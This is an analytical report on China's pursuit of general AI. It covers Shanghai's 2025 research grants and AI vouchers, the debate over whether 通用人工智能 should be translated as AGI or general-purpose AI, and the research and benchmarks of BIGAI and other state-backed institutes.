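The other programme with "general AI" in its title began on 30 April 2025. Shanghai's Science and Technology Commission ran it with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025), a notice to its researchers, translates the title as "Large Models for Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese title puts "general AI" directly before "large models", with no word for "for". The guide for applicants, 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), uses "general AI" only in the programme's name and does not define it.

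The laboratory had a large part in running the programme. Applicants delivered their papers to its offices, and its budget rules applied to their projects. Before signing a contract, each successful team had to agree with the laboratory on the project's outputs, performance measures and evaluation method, or lose the grant.

On 14 October 2025 the science commission approved 21 projects and 9.75 million yuan (about $1.4 million) of city money in 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项的立项通知* (2025). The guide fixed the grant for each of the 18 technical projects at 500,000 yuan, for a total of 9 million. The other 750,000 yuan went to three studies of policy and management, which works out at 250,000 each, the most the guide allowed.

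In a second stage, one project with an "excellent" evaluation in each of the nine technical directions could qualify for another 1 million yuan. One management study could qualify for another 250,000. If all ten qualified, the second stage would cost 9.25 million yuan and bring the total to 19 million.

The 上海市科学技术委员会's *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项（第一批）立项清单* (2025) lists the approved projects, which cover a wide range of research. Two teams work on robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills. Two others study agents that must plan long and complicated tasks, during which current models tend to lose information. Two more are trying to improve poor training data. Other projects cover robots that combine touch, force and vision, models that can follow long videos, language models whose answers people can trace to a source, and methods for detecting AI-made content.

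One project in the direction on reasoning for scientific tasks uses large models to analyse how traditional Chinese medicines work. The guide's aim for this direction was to improve a model's ability to reflect on its reasoning and backtrack after a mistake, with a test on at least one scientific task. The project is thus an application, but it may also produce a method that works elsewhere.

The direction that sounds most like AGI covers models that "evolve" by themselves and together with other models. Shanghai's guide describes models that keep learning, update their knowledge and respond to feedback from a changing environment, which is more modest than the runaway self-improvement that *Qiushi* warned about. One of the two grants went to continual learning shared between local devices and the cloud, and the other to models for diagnosing brain disease. Solving these problems would be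 useful and might help someone build AGI, but neither grant is for a system that redesigns itself without limit.

Universities and their research institutes lead all 18 technical projects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its industrial research institute have eight, and Fudan University has five. The three smaller studies include one on how well the programme is managed and one on tracking frontier research. All 21 projects were due to run from 1 November 2025 to 30 October 2026. Grants of 500,000 yuan can pay for students, experiments and some computing time, but not for training a frontier model. The projects show that the city was willing to support early-stage work on general AI, at the scale of ordinary academic grants.

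### The subsidies of July 2025

Shanghai offered much larger sums for using AI. On 28 July 2025 the industry commission issued 12 measures to expand the use of AI (*上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*), including three kinds of voucher.

| Voucher | Total | Usual support |
|---|---:|---|
| Computing power | 600 million yuan | Up to 30% of rent |
| Large models | 300 million yuan | Up to 50% of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan |
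| Corpora | 100 million yuan | Up to 30% of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan |

The total is 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million, but some press reports gave ten times as much. *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* (Jin, 2025), published by the financial news service Yicai, put the total at 10 billion yuan. City News Service (2025) listed 6 billion for computing, 3 billion for models and 1 billion for data. Each figure is exactly ten times the one in the official text, so the likely cause is a mistranslation of 亿, which means 100 million. The city's own English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (Shanghai Municipal People's Government, 2025), gives the correct amounts for the computing and model vouchers, 600 million and 300 million yuan.

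The normal limit on the computing subsidy rose from 10% of rent in 2023 to 30%, and the city and its districts could together cover all of this rent for young, small companies for up to a year. Companies no longer had to be developing large models to qualify. The model vouchers were for customers, who could use them to pay for access to another firm's model or to install one on their own machines. The vouchers directly support diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. They may also help model developers, because their customers have more to spend.

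The vouchers are worth about 100 times the first stage of the research programme. That ratio exaggerates the gap between spending on use and on research, because developers can also use computing vouchers and the July measures include other money for research. Point 4 lists "new-generation general AI" among eight priority areas, which also include basic AI theory, chips, embodied AI, software and brain-computer interfaces. The city can pay up to 30% of the cost of a project in these areas, up to 50 million yuan. A single grant of 50 million yuan would be five times the first stage of the research programme. But the measures do not set aside a share for general AI, so it competes with the other areas for the same support.

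The largest sum for a single recipient is in point 6, under which a new AI research institute led by a leading scientist can receive up to 500 million yuan over three to five years. This would be a more plausible way for Shanghai to finance a serious attempt at AGI than the small research grants, but the text does not require such an institute to work on general AI.

The July measures were part of a wider programme from December 2024, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案*, in which the city government committed to following the technical frontier while letting applications lead. The programme's goals for the end of 2025 included more than 100,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity citywide, about 50 successful examples of open industry corpora, and three to five incubators for large-model companies.

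### What Shanghai issued in 2026

General AI remained in Shanghai's policies in 2026. On 13 April the General Office of the Shanghai Municipal People's Government issued its *Implementation Plan for the National Pilot Zone for Digital Economy Innovation* (2026), with goals for 2028. According to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai* (2026), a news summary, the plan includes faster development of a "new generation of general artificial intelligence", intelligent software and intelligent computing systems. All three were already among the priorities of July 2025.

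Shanghai's 2026 programmes with project funding did not use the name "general AI". The industry commission's call for that year (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于组织开展2026年度上海市“人工智能+”及科学智能“百团百项”项目申报工作的通知*, 2026) has two directions, AI+ and AI for science. The first covers large models and agents in particular industries, and robots in places such as factories, shops and hospitals. In the second, the commission wanted young scientists to solve problems that matter to industry and then start companies. The call of April 2025 had treated both scientific and embodied intelligence as branches of general AI, so Shanghai could continue to support the same kinds of work without the label.

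In May, Xinmin Evening News (2026) reported on a press conference about the city's plans to 2030. The official Tang Wenkan said Shanghai was providing 1 billion yuan in computing, corpus and model vouchers every year, partly to support one-person companies. This confirms the scale of the 2025 subsidies and suggests they have become a regular expense. He also described an AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan, which is investment capital and so not comparable with annual grants. The targets he gave for 2030 were 100,000 humanoid robots in factories and the use of AI agents by more than 80% of larger industrial companies.

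On 7 July, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 also issued measures for factories, *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026). A company can receive up to 40 million yuan towards renting computing power for industrial models and agents, and up to 5 million each for using large models and buying corpora. Technical work on industrial models, AI coding and "physical AI" (AI that deals with the material world) can receive up to 20 million. The term general AI does not appear in the text. In August the commission issued a plan for the software industry, *上海市软件和信息服务业发展“十五五”规划*, whose main numerical goal for 2030 is an industry worth 4 trillion yuan.

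## Does the Chinese term mean AGI or general-purpose AI?

Whether such documents are evidence of intent to build AGI depends partly on the translation of 通用人工智能. If officials mean AGI, a policy to promote it is evidence that human-level AI is a goal, but if they mean general-purpose AI, it shows only that the state funds work with that label. Shanghai's officials put robots, drone swarms and brain-computer interfaces under the heading of general AI, and Beijing's translators wrote "AGI" in a passage that covers customer support in finance.

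The two meanings also overlap, since any AGI system would be general-purpose. An official who writes about general-purpose AI has therefore not ruled out AGI, and may see it as a later stage of the same technology.

### The words and their origin

The term 通用人工智能 combines 通用 (tōngyòng, general or for common use), 人工 (réngōng, artificial) and 智能 (zhìnéng, intelligence). 通用 is an ordinary word that also appears in the Chinese name for General Motors, 通用汽车. The term literally translates as "general artificial intelligence", in which "general" describes the AI, whereas in "artificial general intelligence" it describes the intelligence.

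Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argue in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, that this difference matters. In their view, "general intelligence" suggests the human mind, with its emotions and consciousness, while "general AI" need only be a broadly capable kind of AI. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the Chinese term referred to a search for such AI, which might match human abilities, fall short of them or exceed them. They found that 人工通用智能, a Chinese phrase with the English word order, was far less common, and they hoped it would not catch on.

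A dictionary can't settle the matter, however. In the bilingual list of search terms at the end of the same study, Hannas and colleagues translate 通用 as "general-purpose" in 通用系统 ("general-purpose system") but as "general" in 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence").

The term's history supports reading it as AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, that study's lead authors, later recounted it in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. His colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese name for the same concept. Goertzel later acknowledged that he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI".

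If this account is right, the word order is poor evidence that the term means something weaker than AGI, because Wang chose that order for the same idea Goertzel called AGI. But Wang's definition of intelligence, as quoted by Hannas and colleagues, does not depend on a comparison with people. He defined it as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine could meet that definition and still be worse than people at most tasks. Officials writing in 2023 also did not have to follow Wang's usage, and many may never have heard of him.

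### The case that the terms are interchangeable

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They defined AGI loosely as the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can, and concluded that China and the West were discussing the same "endgame".

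Scientific papers that give the English term in brackets after the Chinese one are easy to find. Miao Qinghai and colleagues (2024) give "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" after the Chinese term in the abstract of *从基础智能到通用智能*, a survey of generative AI in a Chinese automation journal. They also treat AGI as separate from generative AI, and its future as still to be discussed. Such papers are good evidence that many Chinese researchers regard "AGI" as the standard English equivalent.

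But the brackets show only which English term a writer chose, not what the writer meant by it. Beijing's local standard for testing household AI also has the English term beside the Chinese one, yet its definition doesn't require human-level ability. If Chinese writers use "AGI" as loosely as they use 通用人工智能, the terms can be interchangeable and both mean general-purpose AI.

CSET's usage has also varied. *China's Cognitive AI Research* equates "broadly capable" AI with AGI in its summary, then translates the Chinese term as "General Purpose AI" a page or two later. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) define general AI as a hypothetical state in which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. In 2022 the same lead authors had expressly refused to tie the term to human-level ability. Saying that China is pursuing general AI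 is therefore a much stronger claim under the 2025 definition than under the 2022 one.

Hannas and colleagues also argued in their 2022 study that it didn't matter whether Chinese research led to human-level AI, because broadly capable software that acts on its own would strengthen the Chinese state about as much. That may be a sensible approach for an analyst who wants to warn about future capabilities, but it doesn't help determine what China's leaders want.

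### The case that context decides

CSET's translators, by contrast, chose "general purpose artificial intelligence" throughout their January 2025 translation of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an article based on an interview with the founder of BIGAI. According to a translator's note, they did so because Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition.

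The note adds less evidence than it seems to, because it cites only the 2022 study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues. It also accompanies an article in which "AGI" fits at least as well. Zhu told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values. He wanted it to have "common expressive capabilities" with humans, and he described a test for it inspired by developmental tests for infants. The translators may be right about how most Chinese writers use the term but have chosen the weaker translation here.

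State newspapers offer more direct evidence of what the Politburo meant in April 2023. Heide cites the Economic Daily, which explains the Party's economic policies. Its writers quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition lies somewhere between AGI and general-purpose AI. It does not mention human-level ability, but it includes autonomy and creativity, which most people would not require of a general-purpose tool.

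The more important article appeared in the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. ChinaTalk's Skeptic emphasises it because, he argues, party media in China clarify big policy announcements afterwards. He says the article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as still in its early stages. He takes this to mean that the leaders wanted systems that could do several tasks, not systems that could outthink people.

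The Skeptic leaves out an inconvenient passage from the article. Kyle Chan (2026) quotes it in Chinese and English in *Does China care about AGI?*. According to the passage, specialised AI completes a particular task with a particular set of algorithms, while general AI, "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能), can generalise as a person does. Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech and draws on relevant experience to solve a new problem creatively.

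"Strong AI" often means human-level AI, so Chinese use of the phrase is evidence against the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate. Hannas and colleagues translate it as AGI when they describe a 2018 article by Chinese military academics. The Believer quotes a February 2025 People's Daily article in which Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, described a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". But "strong AI" has no fixed meaning in Chinese either. In an endnote, Hannas and colleagues report that the writer Yang Zuomin ranks strong AI, based on perception, a stage below general AI, based on cognition, with superintelligence above both.

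The 2023 article's comparison with people is also limited, since it concerns how a system learns, by inferring many things from one example, and not how well it performs across all human tasks. Someone watching a chatbot handle an unfamiliar request that year might have described it in similar terms. Chan reads the passage as a definition of general-purpose AI and is probably right, but the article describes something more ambitious than a tool with many functions.

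### Did the 2017 plan set a goal of building AGI?

The same dispute affects the State Council's 2017 AI plan. A participant in the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* recommends an article which concludes that the plan "did not include a goal of building AGI", and finds compelling its argument that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. The user who had reported that China had committed to AGI replied that this "certainly changes things".

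The disputed words in the plan are 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories". Chan notes that they appear once, in passing, as a research topic. The article's conclusion holds even if a translator writes "AGI" here, since a government can fund mathematical theories of AGI without aiming to build it.

The plan's actual goals are for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and none of them mentions general AI in DigiChina's translation. For 2020 the State Council wanted progress in areas such as big data, swarm intelligence and autonomous systems. For 2025 it wanted breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously. The 2030 goals include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. ("Hybrid" here means a combination of human and machine intelligence.)

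Several analysts have nevertheless found an AGI programme in the plan. Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, cites the phrase about data-driven models as evidence that AGI has always been part of what the Party calls "frontier" AI. CSET went further in its 2023 study of Chinese papers, writing that the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI and to gaining a first-mover advantage. But the State Council seeks a first-mover advantage "in the development of AI" as a whole, according to DigiChina's translation of the plan's opening paragraph.

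A better argument for the AGI reading is that the plan's goals for 2030 include brain-inspired intelligence, which CSET and many Chinese scientists consider a path towards general AI. On this view, the State Council set AGI as a goal under another name. This is possible, but researchers also copy features of the brain for narrower reasons, such as saving energy, and the State Council listed brain-inspired intelligence alongside three other fields. The plan is good evidence that officials wanted advanced research on several kinds of AI, but very weak evidence that they had decided to build AGI.

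### A substitution test on Beijing's measures

One way to find out what a term means in a document is to substitute each possible translation and see whether the sentences still make sense. The table does this for three points of Beijing's 2023 measures, using a shortened version of the municipal government's English translation.

| Passage | With "AGI" | With "general-purpose AI" |
|---|---|---|
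| Point 11: develop basic theory for ___ and explore new paths through general agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI | Makes sense. Nobody had built AGI, and researchers disagreed about how to do it. | Makes sense. Large models are only one way to build it. |
| Point 12: apply ___ technologies to government services, such as answering questions about policy | Odd. The city could not apply a technology that did not exist. | Makes sense. A chatbot can do this. |
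| Point 17: apply ___ technologies to city management, with large models for the "urban brain" | Odd, unless the large models of 2023 counted as AGI. | Makes sense. Large models are general-purpose AI. |

"General-purpose AI" fits all three passages, while "AGI" fits only the one about research. The Chinese term also describes the whole policy in its title, so a translator who must pick one English term should use "general-purpose AI". The city's own translators chose "AGI", but they may have taken the standard English term without considering what it implied in point 12.

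The Chinese term could still mean AGI if "AGI technologies" are technologies that come out of the search for AGI. A city could then apply them without having AGI, just as a company can sell magnets developed for nuclear fusion before anyone has a working fusion power plant. This reading is a bit strained for a service that answers residents' questions, but it is not absurd, since OpenAI presented its own chatbots as steps towards AGI.

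Officials may also have used the term in two senses. Those who wrote about brain-inspired research could have meant AGI, while those who wrote about government services meant chatbots. Chinese readers might not have noticed the difference, because the words were the same.

Chan makes the stronger claim that "AI" and the Chinese term for general AI seem almost interchangeable in these measures. Replacing the term with plain "AI" works well in points 12 and 17, where "general" adds little. It works badly in point 11, because developing basic theory for "AI" would include face recognition and every other specialised system, while the three paths listed there are all attempts to make AI more general. Chan is therefore right about most of the policy but not about point 11, which matters most to the debate on AGI.

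The test also helps clarify the title of Shanghai's 2025 research programme. "General-purpose AI large models" is clumsy but clear, while "AGI large models" would imply that the models were already AGI. NYU Shanghai avoided this implication by adding "for", which made AGI the purpose of the models. The organisers may have meant this, but the Chinese title does not establish it.

### Tests for other documents

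Readers can use four clues when they meet the term elsewhere, although each can mislead.

The Latin letters "AGI" in a Chinese text suggest that the writer has the international debate in mind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used them when he said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", as Chan reports. A forum post, *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, discusses a Chinese army newspaper essay that has them in its title. But the letters have also become a marketing term, and Shanghai has a bar called "AGI Bar". Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese online guide with more than 2 million visitors. Among its hundreds of documents, Qian found only two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author. Much of the rest was about making money from chatbots and other AI products.

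A contrast with specialised AI (专用人工智能), as in the People's Daily article, suggests that the term means general-purpose AI, but it could still mean AGI, which is also the opposite of specialised AI. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, the philosopher Yan Hongxiu finds both ideas in the term's first character, 通. She argues that if 通 marks the difference from specialised AI, the priority is for a system to perform across all domains, but that if it expresses a likeness to human intelligence, designers must treat intelligence as a whole and also take human biology into account.

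An explicit mention of human-level ability is the best of the four clues. In a 2025 speech that Chan quotes, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and predicted that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself. Officials could be equally clear, since the search terms that Hannas and colleagues compiled include Chinese terms for human-level AI (人类水平 AI) and superintelligence (超智能). When officials leave such terms out, it is some evidence that they mean something weaker, but they may also be cautious or think the meaning is obvious.

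The last clue is what else the writer discusses alongside the term. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) surveys ChatGPT and the "general AI" technologies around it, then advises Guangdong province on how to develop them, so it is plainly about technology that already exists. Discussion of brain-inspired research or general agents suggests a longer-term ambition. Computing power and data are very weak evidence either way.

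Some Chinese texts remain ambiguous even to a careful reader. Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, observes that technical writers in China have no consistent definition of general AI or agreed way to measure it, and that its promoters exaggerate its benefits to society. When officials borrow the term from engineers and companies, its meaning remains unclear. Some officials may find this ambiguity useful, since a laboratory that wants to build AGI and a firm that wants to sell chatbots can both support a policy on 通用人工智能.

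Either translation makes sense in the Politburo's sentence of April 2023. The Chinese text that Heide quotes mentions the innovation ecosystem and the need to guard against risks, but it has no Latin acronym, no contrast with specialised AI and no mention of human ability. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that the members must have discussed human-level AI, because AGI was almost all people were talking about in the months after ChatGPT's release. The Skeptic answers that they may have been thinking mostly of large language models. Only a record of the discussion could show who is right, and the Politburo does not publish one.

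## What do the state-backed AGI institutes do?

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is much clearer than the Politburo about what it means by 通用人工智能. According to BIGAI's 2026 brochure, scholars abroad call the subject "Artificial General Intelligence", and the institute's logo forms the character 通 from the letters A, G and I. In the brochure, the director, Song-Chun Zhu, calls general AI the original purpose and ultimate goal of AI research. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

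### BIGAI's founder, backers and staff

Zhu specialises in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He spent 28 years in the United States, where he taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in September 2020 to set up BIGAI. The institute is a non-profit based in a former computer market in Beijing's Haidian district, near Peking and Tsinghua universities. The city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology back it, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The brochure also lists the Ministry of Education as a backer.

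BIGAI therefore has national as well as city support, and the national support has grown. In 2023 the science ministry approved a State Key Laboratory that BIGAI runs with Peking University under Zhu's direction. The education ministry backed a programme in which BIGAI and leading universities jointly supervise doctoral students. In 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named Zhu a National Model Worker for his contribution to AI and its industrial use.

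CSET reports that BIGAI has recruited about 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities, and that it has space for 1,000 staff. The actual staff may be much smaller. Neither CSET's summary nor the brochure gives a budget, so it is hard to judge how seriously the institute's backers take its mission.

### "Small data, big task"

Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task". He contrasts it with the "big data, small task" approach of chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to a 2025 Guardian profile that a forum user quotes in *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*. Language models need vast amounts of text, but Zhu wants a system that learns from few examples, as a child does, and can cope with whatever happens around it.

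BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reproduces a March 2025 article from *Science*. In it, Zhu compares language models to parrots, which mimic words, and AGI to a crow, which achieves its own goals in the real world. BIGAI and Peking University supported the article, so it is closer to promotion than independent reporting, although the brochure lists it as coverage by the journal.

In the same article, Zhu describes an agent in terms of three components:

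- **C, the cognitive architecture:** how the agent reasons, learns and makes decisions.
- **U, the potential functions:** what the agent understands about the physical and social world and can do in it.
- **V, the value functions:** what the agent cares about, which gives it reasons to act.

Suppose such an agent notices a cup on the edge of a table. It uses U to predict that the cup could fall and to work out how to move it, and V to give weight to safety. C combines the two into the task of moving the cup and a plan for doing it, so nobody has to give an instruction. Zhu connects this design with a school of Chinese philosophy that gives priority to the mind or heart, and BIGAI describes its aim as giving machines a heart.

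Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe a household agent of this type, called ValuePlanner. It has seven values, which they adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Among them are achievement, pleasure, the safety of the home and "stewardship", or looking after it. They score a sequence of actions τ as

ΔV(τ) = Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

where ΔVₜ lists how much step t contributes to each value, and w lists how much the agent cares about each one. To take invented numbers, suppose an agent gives safety a weight of 3 and stewardship a weight of 1. If steadying a vase adds 2 units of safety and clearing up rubbish adds 4 units of stewardship, the vase is worth 6 and the rubbish 4, so the agent should deal with the vase first. Changing the weights gives the agent a different personality.

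In ValuePlanner, a large language model proposes a list of goals and then criticises it. A conventional planning program finds the actions needed to reach each goal, or shows that the goal cannot be reached from the present state. After each goal, the language model revises the remaining list based on the new situation.

So the part of the agent that weighs values is a large language model, the technology that Zhu believes will never achieve AGI. The setting is also easier than a real home, because no people live there and the agent receives a full list of facts, such as which apple is on which table, instead of having to work them out from images. Zhang and colleagues report that ValuePlanner behaved more coherently over long periods than agents that followed instructions or reacted to needs such as hunger. They judged this with measures they had designed themselves.

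### Tong Tong and the simulated homes

The best-known product of Zhu's programme is the virtual child Tong Tong. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* includes Zhu's account of the character's development, which he gave to Tian Wei, a host on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Tong Tong's first world was a table with toys, and the tasks were to pick up, move and stack them. The researchers then added a room to walk around in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine. Next they added parents, grandparents and a younger brother, then a kindergarten. In the current "AI Town", one task was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat, which meant going back and forth between different people.

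Such a world lets researchers repeat an experiment thousands of times without breaking anything. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes BIGAI's platform, which was built with a video game engine. It has 115 indoor scenes, a connected town and 28 types of interaction with objects. Some of the physical detail is fine enough that a lamp works only if it is plugged in and switched on. The software can recombine rooms and move or replace the objects in them to stop agents from memorising a particular apartment.

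BIGAI plans to extend the simulation beyond one family. The brochure describes simulated societies ranging from companies of up to a thousand agents to a civilisation of as many as 10 billion. One intended use is managing very large cities, which would obviously appeal to a city government whatever it thinks of AGI.

### The Tong Test

BIGAI also proposed its own way of measuring progress. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that no fixed list of tasks can establish general intelligence, because if 100 tasks are too few, there is no reason to think 101 would be enough. It instead requires five features. As in Zhu's account of general AI, the system must handle unlimited tasks, decide for itself what needs doing and act on values, which must fit those of human society. It must also understand how actions lead to results (causal understanding) and have a real or virtual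 body through which it can take part in human life (embodiment).

They define a task as a pair of situations, one at the start and one at the end, such as an empty cup and a full one. Because software can combine objects, people and situations endlessly, it can keep producing new tasks. Testers would grade an agent from level 1 to 5 in vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, and also in values. To test values, they would give the agent no instructions and watch what it did, such as whether it moved a cup away from the edge of a table.

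Peng and colleagues conclude that large language models don't qualify as AGI, partly because these models lack a body and do not set their own tasks. Requiring a body means that a purely text-based system fails by definition, however capable it is. Some researchers would regard a system that could do every office job as AGI even if it could not tidy a room. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, considers standard tests useful for trying out unfinished systems but doubts that general intelligence is precise enough to measure like temperature.

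The 2024 paper is a proposal and contains no test results. A grant from a national research programme paid for the work, which is further evidence that BIGAI's support does not come only from the city.

### What BIGAI's systems have shown

One of BIGAI's strongest results is TongGeometry, a program that solved every problem in IMO-AG-30, a set of geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and outperformed gold medallists on them, according to *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). It also composes problems, some of which olympiads have used. But TongGeometry is specialised AI and relies on large language models to guide its search. It is good evidence of BIGAI's technical ability but not of progress towards a general agent.

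Results in the simulated homes have been weaker. Sun and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error to collect paper balls scattered through several rooms. It finished in 60% of trials, while people always finished. The agent often got stuck in narrow spaces and had trouble moving between rooms. Since the researchers used a standard training method, this result is little evidence for or against Zhu's value-driven design.

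Sun and colleagues also tested 17 models from other developers on eight types of household task. The models received images and descriptions of the scene and could order actions such as picking up an object. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 24.53 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.06 at choosing gifts but only 3.75 at building with blocks.

*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with children. In 333 valid questionnaires, parents rated how well their children, aged three to six, could do 124 things. The researchers then built eight of these activities in a simulated home and marked the models' attempts by hand. Some models did about as well as six-year-olds at packing a suitcase, but all four did much worse on the other seven tasks.

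This comparison is between parents' opinions of their children and the machines' marked performance, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They also left out tasks such as counting to ten because these are easy for machines, and this omission favours the children. Beijing's standard for household AI uses the same eight tasks, so its figures for children may also come from these parents' ratings. If so, the children's score of about 0.55 reflects parents' opinions rather than measured accuracy.

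The models' scores depend heavily on how the testers set up a task. Some models scored above 50 at packing a suitcase in the 2026 study, but the same four models, or closely related ones, all scored below 9 in the test by Sun and colleagues. A low score may therefore reflect the instructions, the available actions or the scoring method as much as the model's understanding of a home.

According to the brochure, "extensive comparative tests" put Tong Tong at the level of a five- or six-year-old child, and the agent surpasses large language models in learning efficiency, autonomy and explainability. The brochure gives no figures for these claims. Sun and colleagues did not test Tong Tong, and the 2026 comparison with children does not include it. Zhu co-authored that comparison, which states that no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, roughly the first six years of childhood.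 Tong Tong could still match a five-year-old on average while lacking some of those abilities, but BIGAI would need to publish its scores to show this.

In late November 2026, the top five models in the public ranking on BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* were all developed outside BIGAI and dated from 2025, and their scores were those that Sun and colleagues had reported. Because the top five included neither Tong Tong nor any model from 2026, the ranking is poor evidence of how Zhu's approach compares with today's large models.

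BIGAI gives more figures for its commercial work. The brochure lists uses in more than 20 industries, including a learning service for over 1.48 million users at China Telecom and a tool that makes lesson preparation 40% more efficient in more than 100 schools. A company with no interest in AGI could sell most of these products. The brochure describes them as Tong Tong working in different professions, but doesn't explain how much they draw on Tong Tong's design.

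### Zhu's view of AGI and the contest with the United States

Zhu told CGTN that AGI is "a big mathematical space" and that Tong Tong is the first AGI agent. In his framework, an agent is a point in the space defined by C, U and V, and it moves through that space as it learns. AGI is a type of system that can be more or less developed. Tong Tong can be an AGI in this sense and still be less capable than a child, so Zhu's statement does not mean that China already has human-level AI.

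Yuan rejected the common contrast between an America that pursues AGI and a China that concentrates on AI+. He argued that most people in companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the word to raise funds and attract attention. In his January 2025 interview, he described the competition between the two countries as a struggle for confidence and control of the narrative. He said Americans have persuaded the world that data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries can't overcome. As a result, in his account, investors elsewhere lose confidence, capital flows to the United States, and the American lead grows.

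Zhu's answer was to "play Go" by looking at the whole board instead of isolated victories. For him, that means intellectual independence and research on other routes to general AI. The argument has some merit, since a country with limited access to advanced chips has good reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. But it is also an argument for funding BIGAI, which avoids giant models and would have much less to offer if computing power decided the contest.

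### The Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also known as the Zhiyuan Institute, does more conventional work. It is a non-profit founded in November 2018 and had about 100 employees in 2023, according to *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. It aims to bring universities and companies together and to support long-term research on the fundamentals of AI. LabIndex, an anonymous directory, lists Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Meituan and Megvii among the academy's founding members, and the city and Haidian district among its supporters. The directory also estimates the academy's budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan a year, without citing a source. That would be at least 30 million yuan per employee at 2023 staffing, so the estimate is not credible without better evidence.

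The Academy became known for WuDao 2.0, a 2021 language and image model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable settings of a neural network), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2025 it released Emu3.5, which learns from text and video by predicting what comes next, and RoboBrain 2.0, which helps robots understand a scene and plan actions. Both extend the methods of large language models to the physical world. The Academy's MetaWorm project, which simulates the nervous system and body of a tiny worm, is closer to brain-inspired AI.

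Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the face-recognition company SenseTime, and the computer scientist Zhou Bowen later succeeded him. Much of its work is on the Intern family of large models. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a 241-billion-parameter model for scientific work. The laboratory built it by further training an Alibaba language model on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific material. In February 2026 it released a larger version, Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion parameters.

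The laboratory's researchers write about AGI. In 2024, Zhou and his colleagues proposed an "AI-45° law" as part of a roadmap to trustworthy AGI. On a graph of capability against safety, progress should follow the 45-degree line, so that neither gets far ahead. But most of the main models from the laboratory and the Academy would make sense as ordinary large-model research even if nobody there expected AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds that large models still account for a significant part of China's AI investment, even as leading state institutes explore alternatives.

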